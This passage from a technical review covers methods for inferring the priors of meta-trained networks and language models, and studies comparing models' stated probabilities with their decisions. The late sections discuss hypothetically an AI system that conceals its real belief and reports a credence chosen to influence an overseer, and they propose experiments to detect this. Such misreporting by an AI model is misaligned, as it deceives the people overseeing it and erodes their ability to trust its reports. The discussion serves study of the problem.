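For urns, the switch was visible in the recovered posteriors after 16 draws but not in the forecasts over those draws. Aswadi and colleagues attribute this to the network behaving more like the list-based predictor early in a sequence. This suggests a problem for the method, because a network that relies more on the list early and more on the broad distribution later has no single prior for the rollouts to recover. In an exactly Bayesian predictor, by contrast, the average of the rollout estimates nearly equals the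 forecast at the end of the prompt.

When the regression network trained on eight tasks received a prompt from a task outside those eight, the recovered posterior matched neither the eight-task list nor the broad distribution. Aswadi and colleagues do not know whether the network had some third posterior or its rollouts failed to meet the conditions under which the method works.

### When the rollouts are valid

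The method assumes that each generated sequence has a hidden task to estimate. De Finetti's theorem guarantees such a task for exchangeable sequences, and Diaconis and Freedman's theorem does the same for Markov chains. A trained network only approximates the ideal forecasts, so its sequences may not be exactly exchangeable.

For tasks like the coin, weaker conditions are enough, because the method only requires the forecasts in each rollout to converge. One such condition is the martingale property, which means that when a network extends a sequence by sampling from its own forecasts, its forecast does not change on average. The rule (k+1)/(n+2) has this property. After three heads in a row, it gives heads a probability of 0.8. Another head raises this to 5/6, a tail lowers it to 4/6, and the average, 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 4/6, is 0.8 again.

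Two weaker conditions allow the forecast to drift on average. One requires the drift to shrink to zero as the sequence grows, and the other requires the absolute drifts to have a finite sum over all steps. A drift of 1/n at step n meets the first condition but not the second. Aswadi and colleagues know of no similar weaker conditions for Markov chains.

Researchers have tested these conditions on TabPFN, a transformer that is trained on synthetic datasets and makes predictions for small tables of real data. According to Aswadi and colleagues' review, Nagler and Rügamer found that TabPFN lacks the martingale property, so they used a different forecasting rule after the first step. Ng and others found that it also violates the shrinking-drift condition, but the uncertainty ranges from its rollouts still contained the true value about as often as they should.

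In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, Fortini, Ng and colleagues (2026) tested the finite-sum condition, but the test required so many samples that the result was inconclusive. They then weakened the condition so that upward and downward drifts can cancel. A small coin network passed the new test, but the results for TabPFN were still inconclusive. *Position* (2025), a paper on the family of networks that includes TabPFN, reports a rougher check in which the average spread of the forecasts fell slightly over the first few generated steps and then held steady.

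Aswadi and colleagues did not verify any of these conditions for their own networks. When the recovered distribution matched one they could compute, they treated the match as sufficient evidence. This works on test problems with known answers, but anyone who needs the method because the prior is unknown has no known distribution to compare against.

### Iterated in-context learning

For a large language model, a single coin-tossing task is a tiny part of what it trained on, and nobody can compute the ideal answer. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a technique that psychologists use on people. They illustrate it with men's lifespans:

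1. Tell the model the current age of a randomly chosen man and ask how long he will live.
2. Draw a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan.
3. Give the model only this new age, as if for a different man, and ask again.
4. Repeat until the distribution of answers stops changing.

Each round keeps only the latest age, so the chain's history doesn't grow as it does in a predictive Monte Carlo rollout. The model supplies the hypotheses, and the experimenter's program generates the data.

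To see why the chain settles on the prior, suppose the model's current hypothesis h is a random draw from its prior p(h). The program draws data d from p(d | h), so the pair (h, d) follows the joint distribution p(h) p(d | h). The model then draws a new hypothesis from its posterior p(h | d). The new pair follows the same joint distribution, so the new hypothesis also follows the prior. If the chain can reach any hypothesis from any other, it approaches the prior from any starting point. This procedure is Gibbs sampling.

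In the example of the safe and risky arms, suppose the prior probability of the good task is 0.6 and the program starts from the hypothesis that the task is bad. It simulates one pull of the risky arm, which pays out with probability 0.2 in the bad task. The posterior probability of the good task is 0.857 after a payout and 0.273 after a failure, so the next hypothesis is "good" with probability 0.2 × 0.857 + 0.8 × 0.273 = 0.39. Over the next three rounds this probability rises to 0.53, 0.57 and 0.59, approaching the prior of 0.6.

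Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each problem with GPT-4. In one problem, the model judged how strongly a protein affects a gene. The chains had settled by the seventh or eighth round, and the result looked like the prior that psychologists had recovered from people. Zhu and Griffiths made this comparison by eye because the human results were available only as plots.

In a stricter test, they also asked GPT-4 for new causal judgements and compared these with the predictions of Bayesian models that used different priors. When the protein promoted the gene, predictions from the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's judgements, against 0.85 for a uniform prior. When it suppressed the gene, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, although the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error (0.26 against 0.27). The recovered prior did better on most measures,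 but often only slightly.

For coins, GPT-4 saw ten tosses and predicted the number of heads in another hundred. The program used the predicted proportion of heads as the bias for the next ten tosses. Chains of these predictions drifted to the extremes, which suggests a prior under which most coins nearly always land heads or nearly always land tails. Experiments with people had given a similar U-shaped result. Zhu and Griffiths did not test this prior against others, because it has only a weak effect on the model's estimates.

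### A false prior from a chain

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) gives another explanation for the U shape. The argument that the chain recovers the prior requires the model to sample from its posterior. Suppose the model instead always reports the observed proportion, so that after three heads in ten tosses it predicts 30 in a hundred. The next ten tosses have a bias of 0.3, and the proportion of heads they produce becomes the new bias. The bias wanders at random until a round produces all heads or all tails, after which it cannot change. Because the bias stays the same on average, a chain that starts at 0.3 ends at all heads 30% of the time and at all tails 70%.

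The U shape then comes from the procedure and is not evidence about a prior. It also develops quickly. If θ is the current bias, the average of θ(1−θ) falls by 10% each round, to 28% of its starting value after 12 rounds.

Cui and Yu propose starting the chains from different values and comparing where they end. A chain that samples from a posterior eventually stops depending on its starting value, while the one that copies the observed proportion does not. They ran this check on six models, with the sampling temperature set to 1, as Zhu and Griffiths had done.

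| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Did the start matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails | Yes, as for a model that copies the proportion |
| GPT-4o | All heads | No |
| Gemma 2 2B | All tails | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Bell shape around one half | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Bell shape around one half | No |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly low shares of heads | No |

The GPT-4o result shows that the check can rule out a prior but cannot confirm one. GPT-4o's chains end in the same place from every start, but Cui and Yu trace this to its tendency to avoid predicting zero heads, which means its chains can get stuck only at all heads. They don't conclude that its prior favors two-headed coins. When they asked about lifespans, each model's chains reached similar distributions from all starting points. None of the six models is the GPT-4 model that Zhu and Griffiths used, so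 the U shape Zhu and Griffiths found could be a real prior or a result of the procedure.

*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) extends the method by repeatedly resampling a language model's answers, partly to obtain priors for learning which variables influence which others. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies the same mathematics to models that train on their own output, with each generation corresponding to one round. It builds on a 2024 proof by Ren and others that if in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, repeated self-training steadily amplifies the biases of the prior. In that work the prior is a preference among patterns in the training data rather than a prior over tasks within an episode.

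### Reading beliefs from activations

The methods so far use only inputs and outputs. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for beliefs inside the network. They trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, for which an ideal predictor must keep track of the probability of each unseen state. Their procedure has four steps:

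1. For every input sequence, compute the exact posterior over the unseen states.
2. Run the network on the sequence and record its activations in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to.
3. Use linear regression to find the map that best predicts the posterior from the activations. Researchers call such a map a probe.
4. Check whether the mapped activations reproduce the posterior on other sequences.

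The first test used a process with three unseen states. Three probabilities that sum to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the possible posteriors for this process form a fractal. Shai and colleagues used the probe to find a plane within the 64-dimensional activations where almost the same pattern appeared. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it was still there when they fitted the probe to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the posteriors among the inputs, the probe mapped every input to the middle of the triangle, which shows that the probe did not impose the pattern on the activations.

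In the second test, the process emits two random bits and then a third bit determined by the first two. It has 36 possible posteriors, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. The network represented these posteriors differently even though it was trained only to forecast the next bit. Distances between its internal representations tracked distances between the true posteriors (R² = 0.95) much better than they tracked distances between the forecasts (R² = 0.31). Probes can therefore distinguish beliefs that look the same when only single forecasts are compared. However, Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations from all layers, because the last layer alone did not show the pattern.

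The probe needs the true posterior for its training, and this requires the true prior, so the method shows that a network represents a known belief but cannot find an unknown one. One could fit a separate probe for each of several candidate priors and see which fits best, but the comparison needs care. With two possible tasks, Bayes' rule says that

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio.

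A probe that predicts the log odds would fit equally well for a prior of 0.1 or 0.9, because its constant term can absorb any error in the prior odds. Shai and colleagues' probes predict probabilities, which a change of prior alters nonlinearly instead of shifting by a constant, so a wrong prior could in principle give a worse fit. Even so, a better fit would show only that the activations hold that posterior in a simple form, and the network might use them differently.

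### Fitting a prior to answers

Instead of running a chain, one can write down a model of how a prior and some evidence produce an answer, then find the prior that fits best. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, do this for questions with a fixed set of answers. For each question i and each answer k, they record the log of the probability that the language model gives to k relative to a reference answer. They assume that

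yᵢₖ = uₖ + δᵢₖ + noise,

where yᵢₖ is the recorded value, uₖ is the log prior odds of answer k, the same for every question, and δᵢₖ is the evidence in question i. The evidence has to be known. They also place a mild Gaussian prior on u, which pulls the estimate toward equal odds. With m questions, the best estimate of uₖ is then the sum of yᵢₖ − δᵢₖ over all questions, divided by m plus a small constant. It is a slightly shrunken average of the answer scores after subtracting the evidence.

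They tested this on shift ciphers, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They gave three small language models random strings and asked which of the 26 shifts had produced them. A random string carries no evidence about the shift, so δ is zero and any preference among shifts must come from the model. Each model had its own uneven distribution over shifts, and the uncertainty around the estimates was fairly small.

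Cheng and colleagues present the recovered distribution as a summary of the language models' preferences, and do not assume that the models reason by Bayes' rule. The recovered distribution depends on the evidence the researcher assumes each question provides. If every question favours answer k by one unit more than assumed, the estimate of uₖ will be one unit too high, because the data depend only on the sum of uₖ and the evidence for k.

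*AutoElicit* (2024) describes a related method for prediction problems. The researchers describe a problem to a language model, have it predict the outputs for a set of inputs, and fit a model such as linear regression to its predictions. The fitted coefficients show which ones the language model was implicitly using. If its predictions do not follow a linear rule, a linear fit has a large error.

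### Fitting a prior to choices

Little published work, even in 2025 and 2026, fits a prior to the choices of a trained acting policy. Among the nearest studies, *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) uses recordings of behaviour on many tasks, not labelled by task, to learn the rewards and a way to infer the task from a recording, but it does not learn the beliefs of the agents that acted. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) describes agents with an explicit prior over action values, learned across tasks, so there is no need to recover it from their behaviour.

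A direct method would compute the optimal policy for each candidate prior, add a model of noisy choice, and pick the prior under which the observed choices are most likely. For the safe and risky arms, this can be done by hand. Suppose the policy is Boltzmann-rational on its last pull, so its log odds of choosing the risky arm are β(0.6v − 0.3), where v is the posterior probability of the good task. The choice rates after a payout and after a failure on the first pull together determine both β and the prior w, though neither rate is enough alone, because the two outcomes shift v by different amounts.

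If the policy pulls the risky arm again 90% of the time after a payout and 20% of the time after a failure, its log odds of pulling again are 2.20 and −1.39. Their ratio is about −1.6 and does not depend on β. Only w ≈ 0.60 gives this ratio, which makes β about 10. Like any estimate from choices, this one depends on the assumed noise model and on the assumption that rewards count equally in both tasks.

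This calculation is easy because there are only two tasks and two pulls. Larger problems would require finding the optimal policy for every candidate prior, which is usually intractable. One could instead meta-train a separate policy for each candidate, but these policies would have training errors of their own, which could look like differences in priors.

### Testing whether any prior fits

All these methods return a distribution, whether or not the system behaves as if it had a prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models behave this way by checking for the martingale property. In their example, a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients, and a company uses a language model to generate the other 50 and decide whether to stop early. The generated results contain no new information, so on average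 they should not change the model's forecast for the next real patient. If they do, the model's own output has shifted its forecast, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

The test has four steps:

1. Give the model n observations from a known source, such as a coin.
2. Have it generate many continuations of m further observations.
3. Check whether the average observation is the same early and late in the continuations, and whether the change between two later observations is uncorrelated with an earlier one.
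4. Run an ideal Bayesian predictor through the same steps and see whether the model's results fall within the range that it produces by chance.

Falck and colleagues kept most continuations short because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step continuations contain at least one error.

Falck and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the models saw 50 coin tosses and generated 25 more, most stayed within the expected range, with GPT-4 as the main exception. When they generated 100 more, more models fell outside it. On numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 failed in other Gaussian settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues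 suggest that instruction tuning may partly explain these two models' results on coins.

Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models became more certain as the number of observations grew, as a Bayesian predictor would. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 fell too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen little data. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

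The choice of reference prior had almost no effect on the result, because with 50 observed tosses a uniform prior and a Beta(1, 11) prior give nearly the same expected range. A clear failure is therefore evidence against every ordinary prior over coins, but a pass gives almost no information about which prior the model has.

A system that fails the test may still have a prior. The test assumes that the order of observations does not matter, but language models train on text, where it usually does. A predictor that gives some probability to a coin whose bias changes over time could follow Bayes' rule exactly and still lack the martingale property. Its prior would include changing coins, so methods that assume a fixed task would recover it incorrectly.

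The test can also fail to detect that a system has no exact prior. The predictor in the earlier example gives equal weight to a list of two coins, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, and to the uniform distribution. After ten heads it forecasts heads with probability 0.858, and after one more toss sampled from that forecast, its average forecast is 0.856. An observer would need a very large number of continuations to detect a drift this small.

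### Replies to the martingale test

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian and measure their extra log loss compared with a Bayesian predictor. If the data follow the Bayesian predictor's own distribution, this extra loss is the divergence from the earlier split of log loss, summed over the sequence. They also show that the average extra loss from presenting the same examples in an arbitrary order has two parts. The first is the loss that would remain after averaging the forecasts over all orders, and the second is the loss added by using a single order, which measures sensitivity to order.

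One test used two versions of the Qwen2.5 model on sequences of 256 symbols and mixed each forecast with 1% of a uniform distribution. For a two-symbol source, the extra loss at the next step was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. For four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits, respectively. The forecasts were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to a simple rule that uses the observed frequencies, especially after few observations, when that rule gives unseen symbols a probability of zero.

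These numbers support the claim that the models predict well, but they provide little evidence about the prior. The smaller model's two-symbol forecasts were off by about four percentage points on average. After 256 observations, forecasts from two common priors, Beta(½, ½) and the uniform distribution, differ by at most 0.2 points. The model's errors are much larger than this difference, so forecasts this late in a sequence cannot show which prior it has.

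The method in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) requires the model to behave like a Bayesian predictor, so it encourages forecasts that do not depend on the order of the examples and discards generated data that do not look Bayesian. The remaining output is easier to interpret as coming from a prior, but that prior describes the model together with the filter, and the model might behave differently without the filter.

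## Do a system's reported credences match the prior it acts on?

The methods so far infer a prior from forecasts, choices or activations. Asking the system for a probability looks simpler, and with a language model it takes one prompt. The probability it states is its reported credence. Reports and actions are separate outputs, each shaped in training by the losses that apply to it, so a report can differ from the prior behind the actions even in a perfectly trained network.

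Many meta-trained policies cannot report credences. An RL² agent playing the safe and risky arms outputs only a choice of arm, so it cannot state how likely the good task is. To get a report, a designer has to add an output and choose a loss to train it. Language models can state probabilities without this step because their training text contains many such statements.

### A report given after evidence

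A system may report its current posterior when the listener wants its prior. Suppose training draws the good task in 30% of episodes, and the risky arm pays out with probability 0.8 in the good task and 0.2 otherwise. After one payout, an accurate report is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. The listener can recover the prior by dividing the reported odds of 1.71 by the likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which gives odds of 0.43, or a probability of 0.3. This works only if the listener knows the likelihoods and the system updates by Bayes' rule.

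A question put to a language model is part of the model's history. A prompt that describes a patient or a coin is already evidence about the kind of task, so no prompt can elicit the model's prior before it has seen any evidence.

### Reports learned from text and approval

Reported probabilities track the frequency of events only if something in training rewards that. Let p be the probability of an event, r the reported probability, and y = 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The squared error (r − y)², or Brier score, is on average (r − p)² plus a term that does not depend on r, so its average is lowest at r = p. The same is true of log loss. Losses with this property are called proper scoring rules.

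A system trained on human approval may not learn to report its actual credence. Suppose raters judge a reported probability r by the Brier score but add a bonus of 0.4r because they like confident answers. If the system's credence is p, its expected loss is lowest at r = p + 0.2, so it learns to report 0.9 when p is 0.7. Its actions were trained on a different loss and can still fit a credence of 0.7.

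Training on text creates a similar problem. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a language model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. *ConfTuner* (2025) addresses the same gap by fine-tuning models with a proper scoring rule on the words that state their confidence.

Small models' confidence reports can be uninformative without training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked only for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a less extreme result in a larger set of 15 frontier models, where the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

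A network may contain information that its reported credences leave out. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a forecasting model's stated probabilities with a probe of its activations, over 3,020 forecasts. When the model stated 0.93, it was right 70% of the time. The probe ranked right answers above wrong ones about as well as the stated probabilities did, but its average calibration error was 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Some of the probe's better calibration comes from the researchers having fitted it to whether answers were correct.

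### A calibrated report and a weighted loss

A system's reported credences can be perfectly calibrated and still differ from the prior it acts on. In the earlier case, the good task makes up 30% of episodes and its loss counts three times, so the effective prior is 0.5625. Suppose the network also has an output that reports the probability of the good task and is trained with unweighted log loss. By the argument for predictors, this output learns the posterior under the sampled distribution, where the prior is 0.3. The action output learns the optimal policy for the effective prior.

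| History | Reported probability of the good task | Probability that the actions fit |
|---|---|---|
| No pulls | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Risky arm paid out | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Risky arm failed | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The odds in the right-hand column are always three times those in the middle one, because the evidence multiplies both by the same likelihood ratio. As evidence accumulates, the two probabilities converge toward 0 or 1, but their log odds still differ by ln 3, about 1.10.

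Anyone who knows the payoffs could see from the first pull that the network's choices don't match its reported credence. It reports 0.3 and explores, although exploring is worthwhile only above 0.4. On the final pull, it chooses the risky arm whenever it reports a credence above 0.25, although the payoffs justify that only above 0.5.

Weighting the report's loss in the same way would raise the first report to 0.5625. The report would then match the actions, but it would be miscalibrated, because only 30% of episodes contain the good task. With unequal weights, the report cannot both be calibrated and match the actions.

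Choices cannot separate a prior from a reward scale, so the same actions also fit a prior of 0.3 with rewards in the good task counting three times as much. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) raises this difficulty for language models. An experiment that compares reported credences with actions therefore has to fix the payoffs or allow for unknown payoffs.

### Whether the reports fit one another

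If a system's reported credences contradict one another, no single prior matches them all. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that the judgements of models of that time often broke the rules of probability, in systematic ways that resemble human errors. When the models were asked for the same judgement repeatedly, their answers varied most for events of intermediate probability, as people's do.

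The strongest models now do much better. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven models' probabilities obey the law of total probability, under which P(X) equals the sum of P(z) P(X | z) over the values of a hidden variable z. In one kind of item, X is a claim and z is whether a news source is careful, which the model judges from the source's record. Potash gave every model the same 1,590 prompts and asked for each probability in a separate conversation. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the values implied by their other answers by an average of 0.08 and 0.12 in log odds, which is less than two percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had inconsistencies of 0.27 to 0.35 that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

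Another measure is how much a bettor could profit from the contradictions without risk. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-OSS-120B with 14 related questions for each of 100 stock-days. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the stake and reached 1% on six of the stock-days.

These inconsistencies are much smaller than the gap of 1.10 in the two-arm example, so they would not hide a mismatch of that size in the better models. Reports can also be coherent and still not match the prior the system acts on, as in the table, where they satisfy the law of total probability to two decimal places (0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 ≈ 0.30).

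### Bets and decisions against stated probabilities

Most experiments on language models compare a stated probability with a choice about the same case. Both reflect posteriors, so the experiments test whether the two outputs agree and do not measure a prior over tasks.

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's probability and asked them to bet. At most 79% of any model's bets were on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models bet against that side more often than not.

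The betting prompt contained the market price and the first question did not, which complicates the comparison. A model that takes the price as evidence should move its estimate toward the price and bet less, but this alone would not reverse the direction of its bet. The price can therefore explain small bets more easily than bets on the wrong side. The directions of the models' bets were also 85 to 90% correlated across two different instructions about what to maximise. The bets agreed with each other much better than with the reports, as expected if betting and reporting were learned separately.

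Mismatches also occur within a single response. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on 200 cases from 20 datasets, with five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing each decision. In one case, the model decides whether to support a student who might drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the model should intervene when its probability of dropout is above 100/1,100, or 0.091. When the models answered directly, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same response. Adding the costs also moved the stated probability by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would, although the evidence was the same.

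Reasoning before answering reduced the contradictions to between 5 and 8% for the three models that did best with it. Fine-tuning also helped. The researchers computed the decision implied by each model's own probability and trained the model to output both. For two of the larger Qwen models and the largest Gemma model, fine-tuning with written reasoning brought the error below 2% on familiar descriptions. Fine-tuned models that answered directly still erred on 16 to 43% of decisions when a whole class of descriptions had been absent from training. Training can therefore link a model's stated probability to its decision, but the link depends partly on how the problem is worded.

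*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more literal example from a grid world. It analysed 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, which had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way anyway. They also estimated how much value each action lost compared with the best action under the belief decoded from the model's activations. This loss fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it. The 0.47 figure is shaky because the values came from a model that predicted only 29% of actions before reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

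### Tests with unknown payoffs

The studies by Pal and by Yamin and Fernandes state the payoffs and assume that the model adopts them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, drop this assumption. They asked for a probability of illness and for a diagnosis in separate conversations. Two properties should hold if the stated probability is the belief behind the diagnosis:

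- Once the stated probability is known, the model's choice gives no further information about whether the patient is ill.
- As the stated probability rises, choices shift toward actions that are relatively better when the patient is ill.

The researchers tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. The first property failed in all 16 combinations of model setup and task, so the models' choices used information that their reports left out. To measure how large the failure was, they predicted the true diagnosis from the report alone, then from the report and the choice. Adding the choice reduced the squared error by about 15% for Llama and by 5 to 6% for the others. The second property clearly held in nine combinations and clearly failed in one.

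The two-arm network would pass both tests on its final pull, because its choice depends only on its report and switches to the risky arm when the report rises above 0.25. If a test allows any payoffs, this behavior is consistent with an agent that has a belief of 0.3 and cares more about the good task. Such tests can detect a report that omits information, but not one whose odds differ from those of the effective prior by a constant factor.

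### Where reports and choices agree

The best evidence of agreement comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three of the questions asked for a probability in some form, and 13 asked for a decision. The researchers then tested whether a single number z per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict all the answers. For a decision, they assumed

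log odds of acting = a + b × log odds of z, with b positive,

where a and b depend on the question.

For the most capable models, the number inferred from some answers ranked the held-out answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. In the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. For weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary.

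A model's reported credences and its actions can agree on ranking but differ in scale. The formula gives each question its own threshold, the value of z at which the model is equally likely to act or not. The researchers compared these thresholds with the ones their prompts implied. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were the closest match, while weaker models often had a higher threshold when the prompt described the same decision as a bet. In the two-arm network, the fitted threshold is 0.25 and the implied one is 0.5, so this method would detect the effect of the loss weights.

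Some of the remaining disagreement arises because the reports and decisions come from different runs, and a difference in reasoning between runs can be enough to make them disagree. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Reports also predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning.

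Studies of abstention, in which a model may decline to answer, find a similar split between ranking and scale. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models Use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for a separate calibrated measure of confidence. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds that models keep answering when the penalty for errors is high enough that abstaining would be the better choice, given their stated confidence.

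A closer test would compare the prior a model states with the prior that fits its in-context predictions. *AutoElicit* describes such a comparison, between a prior obtained by asking the model and coefficients fitted to the model's predictions. For problems without a known form, iterated in-context learning could supply the second prior. The comparison has a clear answer only if the predictions come from approximately Bayesian inference, which *AutoElicit* treats as a separate question to test.

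### Reports that follow from training on choices

Training a model only on choices can change its reports, so reports and actions are not entirely separate. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices that followed randomly chosen weights for the attributes of each option. The weights the models then reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights their choices revealed. Without this fine-tuning, the correlations were close to zero, so common sense about people's preferences cannot explain the result.

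Training a model on decisions alone can leave its reports accurate or misleading, depending on model size and training time. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters trained this way scored 0.82 on decisions and about 0.25 on the faithfulness of its reports at an early checkpoint. Later it scored 0.92 and 0.83. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters made good decisions but had negative faithfulness scores.

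A model's reports can be accurate without coming from the process that produces its choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that fine-tuning may have given the models a stored fact about their preferences, which they retrieve when asked. The experiments were also about preferences, and a prior over tasks might behave differently.

### Insincerity or two objectives

A system that states one probability and acts on another may be concealing its real belief. To do so, it must represent the more accurate probability and report a different one because it benefits from doing so. Alternatively, the mismatch may arise because training rewarded the system's reports and actions through separate losses, in which case it serves no purpose.

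The two-arm network shows that the second reading is possible. Its report minimizes log loss, its policy maximizes the weighted return, and misleading a listener would improve neither. Much of the evidence from language models also fits this reading. The small models contradicted themselves within a single response, which would not hide a belief well, and training the outputs together reduced the contradictions. But comparing reports with choices cannot establish which reading is correct. Yamin, Tang and colleagues say that their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated agent.

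An experiment could distinguish between the readings by varying the loss weights and the consequences of the report independently. It could use the two-arm network with the good task in 30% of episodes, and add an overseer who unlocks the risky arm only if the first report exceeds a threshold. The network would see the threshold, which would vary from episode to episode.

1. Train one version with a report scored only by log loss. Its first report should stay at 0.3 whatever the threshold. Its gap from the actions should be ln 3 when the good task's loss counts three times and zero when it counts once.
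2. Train another version with a report scored only by its effect on return. When the good task counts three times, exploring is worth more than playing safe, so the first report should rise above 0.4 when the threshold is 0.4 and above 0.8 when it is 0.8.

If the gap changes with the loss weights but not with the threshold, that supports the two-objective explanation. If it changes with the threshold, that shows the report serves to influence the overseer. Calling the report insincere would also require showing that the network represents the accurate probability and uses it in choices the overseer does not control, such as whether to stay with the risky arm after a failure.

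Once a language model is trained, researchers can keep the evidence fixed and vary who will read its report and what the reader will do with it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues tried a limited version by telling models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error. The reports from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question, while Llama's changed more. No reader in that test could reward or restrict the models, so changing a report could not get a model a better outcome. Reports that vary with the reader would not be enough to show that a model is pursuing an outcome, because approval training can also teach it to sound more certain to some readers than to others. Better evidence would be a report that shifts toward whatever answer gets the model an outcome that its other choices show it favours.

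## What happens on tasks the training distribution left out?

A policy whose reports and actions agree on every training task can still fail on a task that training sampled rarely or never. Training can leave out a task in three ways, and how the policy fails depends on which one occurred.

- A rare task is one that training draws, but seldom. The policy starts with a small probability for it, and evidence can raise that probability.
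- An absent task is one that training never draws, although the tasks it does draw can produce the same histories. The policy has practised on these histories and takes them as evidence for a task it knows.
- An impossible history is one that no training task can produce. The training objective gives no weight to what the policy does after it.

### Rare tasks

Write V*(θ) for the expected return of the best policy for task θ, so that the regret of policy π there is V*(θ) − V(π, θ). Its average over training is

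R̄ = Σ P(θ) [V*(θ) − V(π, θ)].

Every term in the sum is zero or more, so no term exceeds the total. For any one task, P(θ) [V*(θ) − V(π, θ)] is therefore at most R̄, and dividing by P(θ) gives

regret on θ ≤ R̄ / P(θ).

In the problem with the safe arm and the risky arm, suppose the good task appears in 5% of training episodes. The best policy pulls the safe arm twice, for an average regret of 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. The bound for the good task is 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, which equals the policy's regret on that task, so no tighter bound of this form can hold for every problem.

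The bound is more informative when episodes are long. For a bandit with K arms and rewards between 0 and 1, some learning rules have a regret over H pulls of at most a constant times √(KH) on every task. The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest average regret of any policy, so its average is also within this limit. If P(θ) is positive, its regret per pull on θ is therefore at most a constant times √(K/H)/P(θ), which shrinks to zero as H grows. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, note that the condition of positive P(θ) is informally called a "grain of truth" and that it guarantees little when time is short. Their example is a news site that can recommend only a few articles before the reader leaves. If P(θ) is one in a thousand, the bound on regret per pull is no better than the trivial one until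 H reaches roughly a million times K.

The result also requires training at the long horizon without discounting rewards. Lange and Sprekeler's agents did not start exploring when their lifetime was extended only at test time. With a fixed discount, the value of learning stays limited however long the episode lasts, so a policy may permanently give up on a rare task.

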